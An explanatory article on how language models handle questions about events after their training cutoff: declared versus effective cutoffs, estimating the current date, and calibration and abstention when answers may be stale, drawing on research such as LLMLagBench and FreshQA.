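# How language models should answer when they cannot know whether an event has happened

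## Why a model cannot see past its training data, and what it can say instead

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. Its developer has to stop collecting at some point, and the model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text covers little or nothing. People go on using the model for months or years after that. Anything that happens after the cutoff is a post-cutoff event, and an answer that was true at the cutoff but has since become false is a stale answer.

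*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) observes that "many facts come with an expiration date," such as the name of the President and the basketball team LeBron James plays for. It also points out that most models learn from a snapshot of the data at one moment.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs a large collection of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights on a much smaller set of examples, many of them conversations, so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing text. After that the weights stay fixed. Nothing a user types changes them, and a copy running in 2027 has the same weights as it did on release day. A model "remembers" a name if its weights make that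 name by far the most likely continuation.

The gap between a model's training cutoff and a user's question is never zero, because testing and release take time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the specification page for one of the company's models, lists a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027. The gap was therefore more than four months on the day of release, and will be more than sixteen months by the earliest retirement date.

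### A file with no clock

A model has no clock, only an impression of "now" left over from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures that impression in two ways. One gives models openings such as "In 2019 there" and checks whether the likelier next word is a past verb ("was", "were") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The first year for which "is" and "will" are likelier is taken as the model's present. Across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, that year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

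Before post-training, two models from the open OLMo2 family gave scattered answers when asked for the current year. Their answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, although their training text ran to 2023. After post-training on example conversations, both models answered 2023 every time.

Then the researchers put a different date into the prompt. The year the models stated followed it 94.6% of the time, over 351 target years, but the year implied by their verbs followed it only 1.7% of the time. A model can apparently repeat today's date correctly and still write as though it were in its training year. The 13 pre-trained models are small (20 billion parameters at most), and the percentages may be quite different for a large commercial system. Still, it would be rash to assume that putting the date in the prompt solves the problem.

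### How the date and the news get in

The company running a service usually supplies the date in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that users normally don't see. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) gives the current date as its example of what the prompt provides in the company's web and mobile apps. These prompts don't apply to the API, which other developers use to build products on the model, so the model doesn't receive the date there unless the developer supplies it.

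Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026; the Korean words mean "system prompt") has a slot for the current date and time and puts the cutoff at the end of June 2026. Anthropic instructs the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" when talking to someone from the date in the slot. The model can calculate the gap between the two dates. The cutoff, the current date and the gap make up a model's information or assumptions about its position in time.

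A system prompt can also tell a model about events after its training cutoff. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt about the weeks in June 2026 when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. According to the passage, Claude "knows about them only from this notice" and should confirm the suspension if anyone asks. Anthropic adds that the situation may have changed since the notice was written. The 30 October version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) gives a model with a January 2026 cutoff the names of four newer models, which it could not have read about in training.

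A prompt contains only what somebody wrote in it, but a search tool can find more. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recommends two such tools to developers who want to give a model information missing from its training data: web search, and a file search that looks through the developer's own documents. When search works, many questions about whether an event has happened become easy to answer. But the user may have switched it off, or the developer may never have connected it, and even when it is available, the model has to recognize that a question calls for it. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) describes models that struggle to decide when to search and rely on outdated knowledge instead, so they give confident, wrong answers.

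### A prime minister in December 2027

Suppose a model has a training cutoff of June 2026, and in December 2027 a user asks it who is prime minister of a country. The model has today's date from its system prompt but no search tool. It can easily produce one name, because thousands of articles in its training text identify that person as prime minister. But in the roughly year and a half since the cutoff, that person may have lost an election, resigned, died, or stayed in office.

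In October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all of the company's current models. The dates for Claude Fable 5 suggest that such models will still have users a year or more after release.

If the model has no record of a change of prime minister, that is evidence that none happened only if the training text would have included one. Had the government fallen in June 2025, newspapers would have covered it heavily, and the model would very probably have learned a different name. But a resignation in June 2027 would come after the training cutoff, so the lack of a record is no evidence either way. "I have no record of it" is therefore informative about the years before the cutoff but not about the time after. How much a user should infer from those words depends on the kind of event.

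When a user asks who holds an office, the model does have an answer, but there is no way to tell from its training data how long that answer stays correct. If the data ends in June 2026, "I have no record of a new prime minister" means "this was the prime minister in June 2026". That is still useful, especially in a country that seldom changes its leader. Anthropic's instruction for this case is to give the latest name from before the cutoff, note that it may be out of date and point the user to web search.

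**A scheduled event.** Suppose the country was due to vote in March 2027 and the date was public before the cutoff. The model's training data then includes the date of the vote but not the result. Given that it is now December, the model can infer that the vote has almost certainly taken place (governments occasionally postpone elections) and that the name in its training data is less likely to be current. If it answers "I have no record of that election", a user could easily conclude that there hasn't been one, when the evidence suggests nearly the opposite.

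Deaths are not scheduled, so if a user asks whether a former prime minister is still alive, the model can go by what its training text showed in June 2026, and perhaps by her age. It could truthfully say "I have no record of her death," but that would be just as true if she had died in July 2026. A user who takes it to mean "she is alive" is concluding more than the model knew.

**An event the user asserts.** Now the user writes that the prime minister resigned last week. This is the first evidence from after the model's cutoff, since the user is writing in December 2027. The claim may be a mistake or a trick, but the model's lack of any record of the resignation is not evidence against it. Replying "I have no record of that" still sounds like contradicting the user. Models have even told users outright that real events did not happen, an error called false denial. Anthropic tells its models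 to neither confirm nor deny such claims, because they cannot check them without search.

### Two other kinds of ignorance

A poorly learned fact behaves differently from an event that happened after the training data ends. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well models recall lists of facts, every model did better on timeless questions than on questions tied to a particular period, perhaps because period-specific facts appear less often in training text. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a similar drop on French trivia, with lower scores for questions about the 2000s to the 2020s, though the drop was smaller for several of the larger models. When the training text contains little about a fact, the model tends to recall it weakly, and asking the same question ten times may produce several different names. More text on the subject would help, and the inconsistency is itself a warning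 that the answers may be wrong.

The model's answer about who is prime minister carries no such warning. When asked ten times, the model gives the same name ten times, as consistently as it names the capital of France. Training it on more text from before June 2026 would only raise the probability it assigns to that name.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for whether models hold back when they should, separates "stale" questions from "answer unknown" questions, which have no documented answer that people agree on and which further details wouldn't help settle. The question of who is prime minister in December 2027 is not in the second group, because anyone with a newspaper that month can answer it. The collection also has a category for false premises, questions that rest on an incorrect statement. "Why did the prime minister resign in 2027?" looks like one of these to a model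 with no resignation in its training data, but the resignation may have happened.

The tense of a question doesn't reliably show whether a model can know the answer. A user who asks who *is* prime minister is asking about a time after the training text ends. A model can answer some questions about the future, such as the date of the next solar eclipse, but cannot answer some about the present, such as which card is lying face down on a table. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested whether a model trained to decline unknowable questions had merely learned to decline questions in the future tense. The model answered 95.8% of 48 answerable questions about the future and declined all 54 unknowable questions about the present. So a model can learn to distinguish unknowable questions from questions about the future, at least on test items like these, some of which contained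 giveaway words such as "hidden" or "covered".

### Answering, hedging and abstaining

A model asked who the prime minister is has several options between stating a name flatly and saying nothing. It can hedge, which means giving an answer with words or numbers that limit its commitment, such as "I think it's still her" or "about 70% likely". It can date the answer by saying when it was true, as in "In June 2026 the prime minister was so-and-so." It can give a conditional answer that covers both possibilities, such as "If the government survived the March election, it is this person; if it lost, it is probably the leader of the opposition." It can also abstain, which means not committing to an answer for lack of grounds. A refusal ("I can't answer that") is the bluntest form of abstention.

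*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines abstention as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum, with expressions of uncertainty at the milder end. It also includes refusals on grounds of harm, which have little to do with missing knowledge.

Their framework scores each exchange from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether the query can be answered at all, whether the model is confident enough in the response it would give, and whether answering fits human values such as safety, privacy and fairness. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For any other scores, the designer chooses how to combine them, and the system may answer in part.

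The prime minister question is answerable and raises no problem with human values, which leaves the model's confidence to consider. Wen and colleagues file most of their post-cutoff material under model knowledge, including ElectionQA23, a set of questions about elections in 2023. But they file SituatedQA, a dataset whose answers depend on when and where someone asks, under the query. Both choices make sense. "Who is prime minister?" doesn't specify a date, and a model that doesn't know today's date cannot fill it in. Once the date is given, the question is complete, but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

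If the designer bases the system's confidence on the strength of its memory, the remembered name scores close to 1 and the system states it without qualification. But for the answer to be right in December 2027, the name must have been correct in June 2026 and have stayed correct since, and a strong memory is evidence only for the first condition.

The same gap can spoil a model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Suppose a model names the leaders of 100 countries with 99% confidence in each, and every name was correct at its training cutoff. If 30 of those leaders have since left office, only 70 of the answers are still correct, so the model is badly calibrated even though it reproduced what was true at its cutoff perfectly.

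Calibration matters for selective prediction, which means answering only when confidence passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. If the confidence scores are good, a higher threshold lowers selective risk but increases over-abstention, where the model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

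OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. If a model is asked who the prime minister is, naming someone without a hedge is therefore either the best outcome or the worst, naming someone with a hedge is second or fourth, and declining to answer is third whether or not the prime minister has changed. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, so it doesn't settle how likely the name must be to still be right before giving it is better than declining to answer.

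## Working out where the model stands in time

A model must work out how long ago its training text ended to judge whether the prime minister it would name is still in office. This calculation requires the training cutoff date and today's date, and the model can be wrong about either.

Even the training cutoff can be hard to establish, although the developer knows when it stopped collecting text. For Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, an older version of Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives March 2025 as the end of the training data. Another Anthropic page gave January 2025. When researchers asked the model, it answered April 2024, and when they quizzed it on the news, its scores collapsed starting with events from December 2024.

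The first two dates are declared cutoffs, which a developer publishes. April 2024 is a self-reported cutoff. December 2024 is an effective cutoff, the date a model's knowledge of a subject reaches when someone tests it.

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Anthropic publishes a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both dates are June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's help page gives a training data cutoff of July 2025. A user who reads only the later date will overestimate by five months how far the model's reliable knowledge extends.

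### Old pages in new crawls

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data*. They argue that a model has a separate effective cutoff for each subject and source. In their example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but most of what the model learned about the tax code dates from 2022.

To find effective cutoffs, they took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected the version of each that was online in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model, and it is low for text that resembles the training data. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

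As expected, models trained on an open dataset called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The training data for RedPajama, a newer model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from the middle of 2019.

Because RedPajama's training data is public, the researchers could search it for the reason. More than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most had come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl made in 2023 collects whatever is on the web that year, including many old pages. Some of the Wikipedia text in these crawls dated back to 2016.

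Developers try to remove repeated text, but their software misses copies that differ in small ways. One dataset held two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. An old version of an article can therefore appear many times in the training text and the newest version only once. Removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier. This happened with the Pile, which by design included its March 2020 Wikipedia three times, when a deduplicated version left out the extra copies.

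So if the prime minister took office two months before the cutoff, pages naming the new leader are outnumbered by years of pages naming someone else. The model may well have been trained on reports of the change and still produce the old name.

The method needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't share, and the models in the study are small by today's standards. Marone said in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team had also analyzed some closed models but couldn't verify the findings without seeing the training data.

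### A quiz on five years of news

Anyone with access to a model can ask it questions, though, and Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) do this in *LLMLagBench*. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and picked out 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. Nobody could have answered these questions reliably before the news broke. A question about the date the actor Adan Canto died is suitable, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 is not, because the holiday falls on the same date every year.

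Each model got the same instructions to answer briefly, not speculate, and write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another language model compared the answers with the correct ones and scored each from 0 to 2. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden drops. PELT cuts the series into stretches, adds up the squared distances between each score and its stretch's average, and adds a fixed penalty for every cut. It chooses the set of cuts with the lowest total. Suppose there are ten scores, five 2s followed by five 0s. Without a cut, their average is 1 and the squared distances add up to 10. One cut in the middle reduces that sum to zero, so PELT makes the cut if the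 penalty is below 10. A second cut would add another penalty without reducing the distances further. Each chosen cut is called a changepoint, and a model can have more than one.

Four of the models show how differently this can turn out:

| Model | Declared cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Last changepoint | Refusals before it | Refusals after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | January 2025 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
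| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 46.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 0.4% | 12.6% |

Grok-4, from xAI, is the most straightforward case. Its score averaged about 1.7 out of 2 from 2021 until late 2024, then fell in two steps, on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025. Its refusal rate before the first drop was 6.5%. The declared cutoff is about right, but the cutoff the model gives for itself is off by a year.

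Claude Sonnet 4 has an earlier changepoint in February 2023, where its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 and its refusals rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. After December 2024 the average was 0.05. If every refusal scored 0, the answers Claude gave averaged about 1.75 both before February 2023 and from then until December 2024. It had less information about 2023 and 2024 and declined more often, but the answers it gave were as good as before.

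GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did nearly the opposite. After its changepoint it still answered about two in three questions, despite the instruction not to speculate. On the same assumption, those answers averaged less than 0.3 out of 2, and most were wrong. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, declined even less often, though the 27-billion-parameter version refused 46.1% of the time after its last changepoint. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the time. A model's knowledge can therefore end without a matching change in its behaviour, and smaller models seem especially prone to this.

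The final changepoints, which fall in different months for different models, are much better evidence of a cutoff than the earlier ones. A changepoint in February 2023 turns up in models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, AI21 and Moonshot. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier changepoints mark separate phases of training, such as a first round on text up to early 2023 and a later round on less material, but it would be odd if nine companies had all finished a phase in the same month. Perhaps the questions got harder from that month on, or news text became harder to come by.

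The scoring isn't perfect either. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as who won a tennis semi-final, so a guess will sometimes be right. The grading model could also give a high mark to an outdated reply, such as that George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", although the boxer died in March of that year.

### The last months are thin

Pęzik and colleagues also keep an online leaderboard that covers newer models and gives each a score for each month. Some models' knowledge declines well before their declared cutoff. OpenAI declares a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, but the model scored 1.86 for May 2024, 1.46 for June, 0.91 for July, 0.89 for August and 0.51 for September. Claude Opus 4.5, with training data to August 2025, scored 1.50 for December 2024, 0.62 for February 2025 and 0 for June 2025.

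The likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years. A resignation in the last month before the cutoff gets a few weeks of news reports, while one from two years earlier also has follow-up stories, encyclopedia entries, books and passing mentions in articles on other subjects. Some models' scores fall more steeply, however. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.57 for November 2024 and 0.14 for January 2025, the month of its declared cutoff.

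Claude 4.6's system prompt seems to have included a patch for this problem. Willison noted that it had a section stating that Donald Trump was the current president and took office on 20 January 2025. Willison attributes this section partly to the model's knowledge cutoff, but the declared cutoff was August 2025, seven months after the inauguration.

In August 2026 the leaderboard listed no models released that year, and its questions stopped on 22 October 2025. A model trained on text up to June 2026 ought to do well on all of them, so the quiz in that form couldn't identify the model's cutoff.

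### Why a model is a poor witness to its own cutoff

Asking a model for its training cutoff is easy but unreliable. In the results of Pęzik and colleagues, self-reported cutoffs were at most about nine months later than the last changepoint, but some were two years or more too early. Four models gave September 2021, and a fifth gave it as one of two answers. That date is the declared cutoff of one of the four, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The others, including GPT-OSS-120B, may just be repeating ChatGPT. A model's training text is written before the model exists, so it can't include the model's own cutoff, but it can include thousands of conversations in which ChatGPT gives September 2021.

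Sparse coverage of the last months before the cutoff also tends to make the cutoff seem earlier than it is. If the training text contains little about the spring of 2026, the knowledge of a model with a June 2026 cutoff may appear to end in winter. A model that has to guess its own cutoff should therefore guess somewhat later than the evidence in its memory suggests.

Models can also know things from after their declared cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o, whose declared cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers admit this may have been a lucky guess, because press reports in October had discussed a possible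 visit. But developers often gather post-training material after the main data collection has ended, so some later news can get in. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, since some models may have been trained to decline questions about a period regardless of what they know about it.

A model therefore has reason to use different cutoffs for different purposes. To judge how long an answer has had to become outdated, it should count from its effective cutoff for that subject, which may be well before the declared one. It should count from the latest cutoff it has evidence for when guessing today's date, since the present can't be earlier than the newest text it was trained on.

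### What year the model takes it to be

The second unknown is the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues distinguish a model's associative current year, which its verb tenses imply, from its declarative current year, which it gives when asked. The associative year comes from pre-training, while the declarative year depends heavily on the example conversations used in post-training. When the researchers moved every year in those examples forward by 200, the model stated that it was 2223. When they removed all the examples containing years, it gave 2021 instead of 2023.

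A model with no information about the date tends to name a year from its post-training examples, and that year may be over before anyone starts using the model.

The figures for the effect of a year in the prompt, 94.6% for the stated year and 1.7% for the tense-implied one, come from a single one-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on prompts that state the year. Without that training, the model gave the right year only about half the time. Results for other models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B got the stated year right every time and the tense-implied year right 53.3% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B scored 29.6% and 25.6%.

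The 1.7% figure also depends on the target years, which ran from 1900 to 2250. Hardly any user will need a model to treat 1988 as the current year. A model in ordinary use has to move its assumed date forward by a year or two, perhaps three, and 1.7% is a poor guide to how often that works. The small model's tense-implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt contained, but with 2029 in the prompt, the model did put both years at 2029.

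The tense test also does not measure how well a model answers questions. A model could be inclined to write "In 2027 there will be" in December 2027 and still warn the user that the prime minister it names may have been replaced, or it could get every verb right and give an outdated name without a caveat. Only a test of the answers themselves can show whether a date in the prompt improves them.

A model is probably most likely to give an outdated answer when nothing in the question suggests that dates matter. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model applied outdated and less protective American standards and expressed no doubt. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's declared cutoff.

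### Estimating the date when nobody supplies it

A model running in somebody else's product may not receive the current date. It can still estimate the date by starting from its training cutoff and adding the delay before its release and the time it has been in use.

Pęzik and colleagues list a release date and a single declared cutoff for 22 models. By those dates, the median delay from cutoff to release was between seven and eight months, and delays ranged from one month to fourteen. Delays for 2026 releases vary at least as much. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two months after its cutoff. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a page on a personal blog, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just under five months after its cutoff, and Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, nearly sixteen months after its January 2025 cutoff.

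The gap between a model's training cutoff and the present grows further while the model is in use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the retirement dates of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5 on the API. Claude Opus 3 has been available even longer. Anthropic formally retired it but kept it available to paying subscribers, and the company's list of models still included it in May 2026, with a cutoff of August 2023.

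Times in the table run from the end of the cutoff month and are rounded to whole months. The last column gives the gap at the midpoint between release and the end of use.

| Model | Cutoff | Released | Gap at release | In use until | Gap at the end | Gap halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months | September 2027 or later | 14 months or more | 8 months or more |
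| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months | January 2027 | 17 months | 10 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | March 2024 | 6 months | April 2026 | 32 months | 19 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | 6 months | May 2026 or later | 32 months or more | 19 months or more |

If people used a model at a steady rate throughout its life, the halfway figure would be the average time between its cutoff and a user's question. The true average is probably lower, because many users switch to a newer model when one comes out.

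Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 is used steadily and retired on the earliest possible date. The gap between its training cutoff and the present is then between 2 and 14 months. A guess of 8 months is wrong by 3 months on average and never by more than 6. A guess of zero, which assumes that no time has passed, is wrong by 8 months on average, and almost the only worse guesses are dates before the cutoff or far in the future. Even a guess of 2 months is closer than zero on every day the model is in use, since the gap is never smaller than that.

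The same reasoning applies when a user asks what year it is. On this schedule, the model is in use for four months of 2026 and eight months of 2027, so "probably 2027" would be right twice as often as "2026", the year its training text suggests.

A model that knows its cutoff but nothing else about its schedule could estimate the date from typical figures. A seven-month delay before release plus half of a year-long period of use comes to a little over a year, so "about a year after my cutoff" is a sensible starting point.

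### Should a model assume a gap by default?

Anthropic has for years told its models to answer like a well-informed person from their cutoff month. This instruction is in Claude Fable 5.1's prompt, and it was already in the July 2024 prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* ("Claude Opus 3 system prompt"), with August 2023 as the month. It treats the model as a visitor from the past, which is useful because such a visitor would expect to have missed things. But the prompt also supplies the date, so it leaves open how much time the model should assume has passed when it isn't given one.

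One objection to a fixed default is that schedules change. Paleka and colleagues found that the delay between training cutoff and release was shrinking, so a model that judged its own delay by earlier models would overestimate it. Gemini 3.5 Flash shows that a model could also underestimate it. This is a reason to keep the estimate loose, and perhaps for developers to tell each model its expected release date during post-training, but not a reason for the model to assume there was no delay.

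A better objection is that the default will be wrong for the model's first users, including the staff who test it before release. With the figures for Claude Fable 5.1, a guess of zero is closer to the truth than a guess of 8 months whenever the real gap is under 4 months, which covers the first two months after release. For the other ten months, zero is further off. Underestimating the gap is also the more serious error, because the model may then present a former prime minister as the current one, whereas overestimating it only adds an unnecessary caveat.

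Some users want the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Researchers who test forecasting, for example, often give a model a past date and ask about later events. An explicit date in the prompt should therefore override the model's default assumption about the date, though models don't always accept the date they are given. Google's Gemini 3 disputed the year when a user told it.

Most conversations also contain clues, such as an error log, a software version the model has never come across, or a question about last week's election. The current date normally can't be earlier than the date on a document. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 has no date in its prompt and a user pastes in a log from 3 March 2027. The log removes the six months before that date from the range, so the estimate moves from about the beginning of March to some time between March and September. People mostly ask about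 logs from the past few hours or days, so early March 2027 is now a very good guess.

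## Estimating whether the answer has changed since training

To judge whether its answer is still correct, a model needs to consider how quickly that kind of fact changes, as well as how much time has passed since training. The chemical symbol for gold won't change in a year and a half, but many football coaches lose their jobs in less time than that.

### Sorting questions by how fast their answers change

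The simplest approach is to sort questions into a few classes. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) uses four classes for FreshQA, a set of 600 questions written by researchers and freelancers. Never-changing answers almost never change (the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II famously kept), slow-changing answers typically change over several years (the number of car models Tesla offers), and fast-changing answers typically change within a year (Brad Pitt's latest film). The fourth class is for questions with false premises, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he didn't play.

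A question can move from one class to another. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but Vu and colleagues noted that it would become a fast-changing question if Musk married again.

In tests without search in April 2023, GPT-4 never got more than 15% of the fast-changing questions right. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones, which makes sense because size doesn't help a model recall something that isn't in its training text. But a model can recognize that an answer has probably changed without knowing the new one, which is a much easier task.

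Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested whether models can tell which questions have answers that change over time. They used questions that people had put to an AI chat assistant, plus some synthetic ones. Linguists labelled each question evergreen (the answer stays the same) or mutable. The researchers trained a small classifier on 3,487 questions and tested it on another 1,270. It scored 0.906 on weighted F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and random guessing scored 0.637. So general-purpose models could already make this distinction fairly well in 2025, at least when asked to.

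The classifier mislabelled evergreen questions as mutable twice as often as the reverse. It made this mistake with a question about the area of Liechtenstein, for example, but this adds little more than an unnecessary caveat to the answer. Mislabelling a mutable question as evergreen is worse, and the classifier did this with "How many works has Stephen King written?" and "What is the most popular social network in the world?"

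Two classes are too few for a decision about a particular gap. Piryani and colleagues use twelve, from "within an hour" to "never". They had Llama 3.3 70B classify each question 13 times and took the most common label. Six graduate students checked a sample and found that 76% of the labels were correct. Six other models, given no examples, chose the same class as Llama only 29% to 40% of the time, but were within one class of it 60% to 76% of the time. Models can therefore usually tell weeks from years, but they are much less reliable at telling one year from a few years, which is the distinction that matters for a gap of eighteen months.

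### Predicting how long a fact lasts

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) predicted how long the answer to a question would stay true. They turned each question and its answer into a statement, such as "Vanness Wu is the judge on Asia Got Talent". Then they added the word "lasting" and two blanks, and trained BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, to predict the duration. One version predicts a single duration, and another gives a probability for each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries.

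Some training examples came from start and end dates in Wikidata, a public database of facts (a businessman lived in Oshawa, Ontario, from 1856 to 1878). The rest came from phrases in news articles that mention a duration, such as a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract.

The system then multiplies its original confidence by the probability that the fact is still true. In Zhang and Choi's example, a system trained in 2018 answers questions in 2021. It is 90% confident that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world, and there is a 95% chance that this hasn't changed, so its adjusted confidence is about 85%. It is 80% confident about who sang the American anthem at the Super Bowl, but that answer has only a 10% chance of lasting three years, so its adjusted confidence is 8%.

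About 65% of the predicted durations for real search questions were within three years of the truth, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. More importantly, the predictions improved the calibration of a question-answering system, T5. On 322 questions, 157 of which had new answers by 2021, T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% on the 2018 answers to 17.4% on the 2021 answers. Its calibration error, the typical difference between confidence and accuracy, was 0.265. Adjusting its confidence for the predicted durations halved this to 0.131. An oracle that set confidence to zero for exactly the answers that had changed did only slightly better, at 0.116.

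Nearly two-thirds of this improvement came from lowering T5's confidence on every question, rather than from detecting outdated answers. When Zhang and Choi lowered it by the same amount throughout, the error still fell to 0.180. The original adjustment also left T5 no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and T5 scored 0.766 before the adjustment and 0.765 after. A second system, which looked up its answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, improved slightly, from 0.629 to 0.654.

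One weakness is that the method ignores when a fact began. When asked about the last volcanic eruption in Iceland, the system answered with the 2010 eruption and predicted that this answer would last ten years. Eight of those years had already passed by 2018, but the system compared the full ten years with the three-year gap from 2018 to 2021, so its confidence stayed high. The answer became outdated when a volcano erupted in Iceland in March 2021.

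Suppose an answer lasts exactly four years and the training cutoff falls at a random point in those years. The chance that the answer still holds a year and a half after the cutoff is 1 − 1.5/4, or about 63%. Comparing the full four years with that year and a half would wrongly put the chance at 100%.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict whether an answer had changed since a model's cutoff. The probe used the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The questions were about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and the researchers used Wikidata to mark which answers had changed. On facts held back from training, the probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93 across six models. Methods based on the model's uncertainty,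 consistency or apparent correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The hidden states can't contain news that the model never saw. The probe presumably relies on signs of change, such as how often a post changes hands, how long the current holder had been there, or reports that a departure was coming. Some later news may also have slipped into the training text. In a simulation where a system could look up only a fifth of its answers, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated ones. A baseline that used each fact's rate of change caught 49%, and choosing at random would catch about 20%. Rate of change therefore explains much of the improvement over random choice, but the model also seems to hold information about particular cases.

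### Questions that don't look time-dependent

The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" obviously depends on the date, but with many other questions this is harder to notice. The question about lead in factory workers' blood, for example, seems to be about chemistry or medicine, but its answer depended on a recently revised limit.

Researchers also mistake changeable answers for fixed ones. Pletenev and colleagues ran their classifier on six popular question sets whose answers are commonly treated as fixed, and found that the answers to about 10% of the questions could change, rising to 18% in the worst set. One set gives Nigeria as the largest economy in Africa, but by 2025 the answer was South Africa. Another question asks how many teams play in the Greek Super League, a number that had fallen from 18 to 14.

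Outdated answers can have serious consequences in medicine. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cancer cases in which an outdated recommendation could delay the right treatment or expose a patient to chest surgery that is unlikely to help. A model may also support the old recommendation with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

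*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested whether models know which version of a guideline a recommendation comes from. When the researchers took multiple-choice questions about current guidelines and changed the year in each to that of an older version, accuracy fell sharply. This suggests that the models had learned many recommendations without firmly connecting them to a year. Such a model will struggle to judge how old its advice is.

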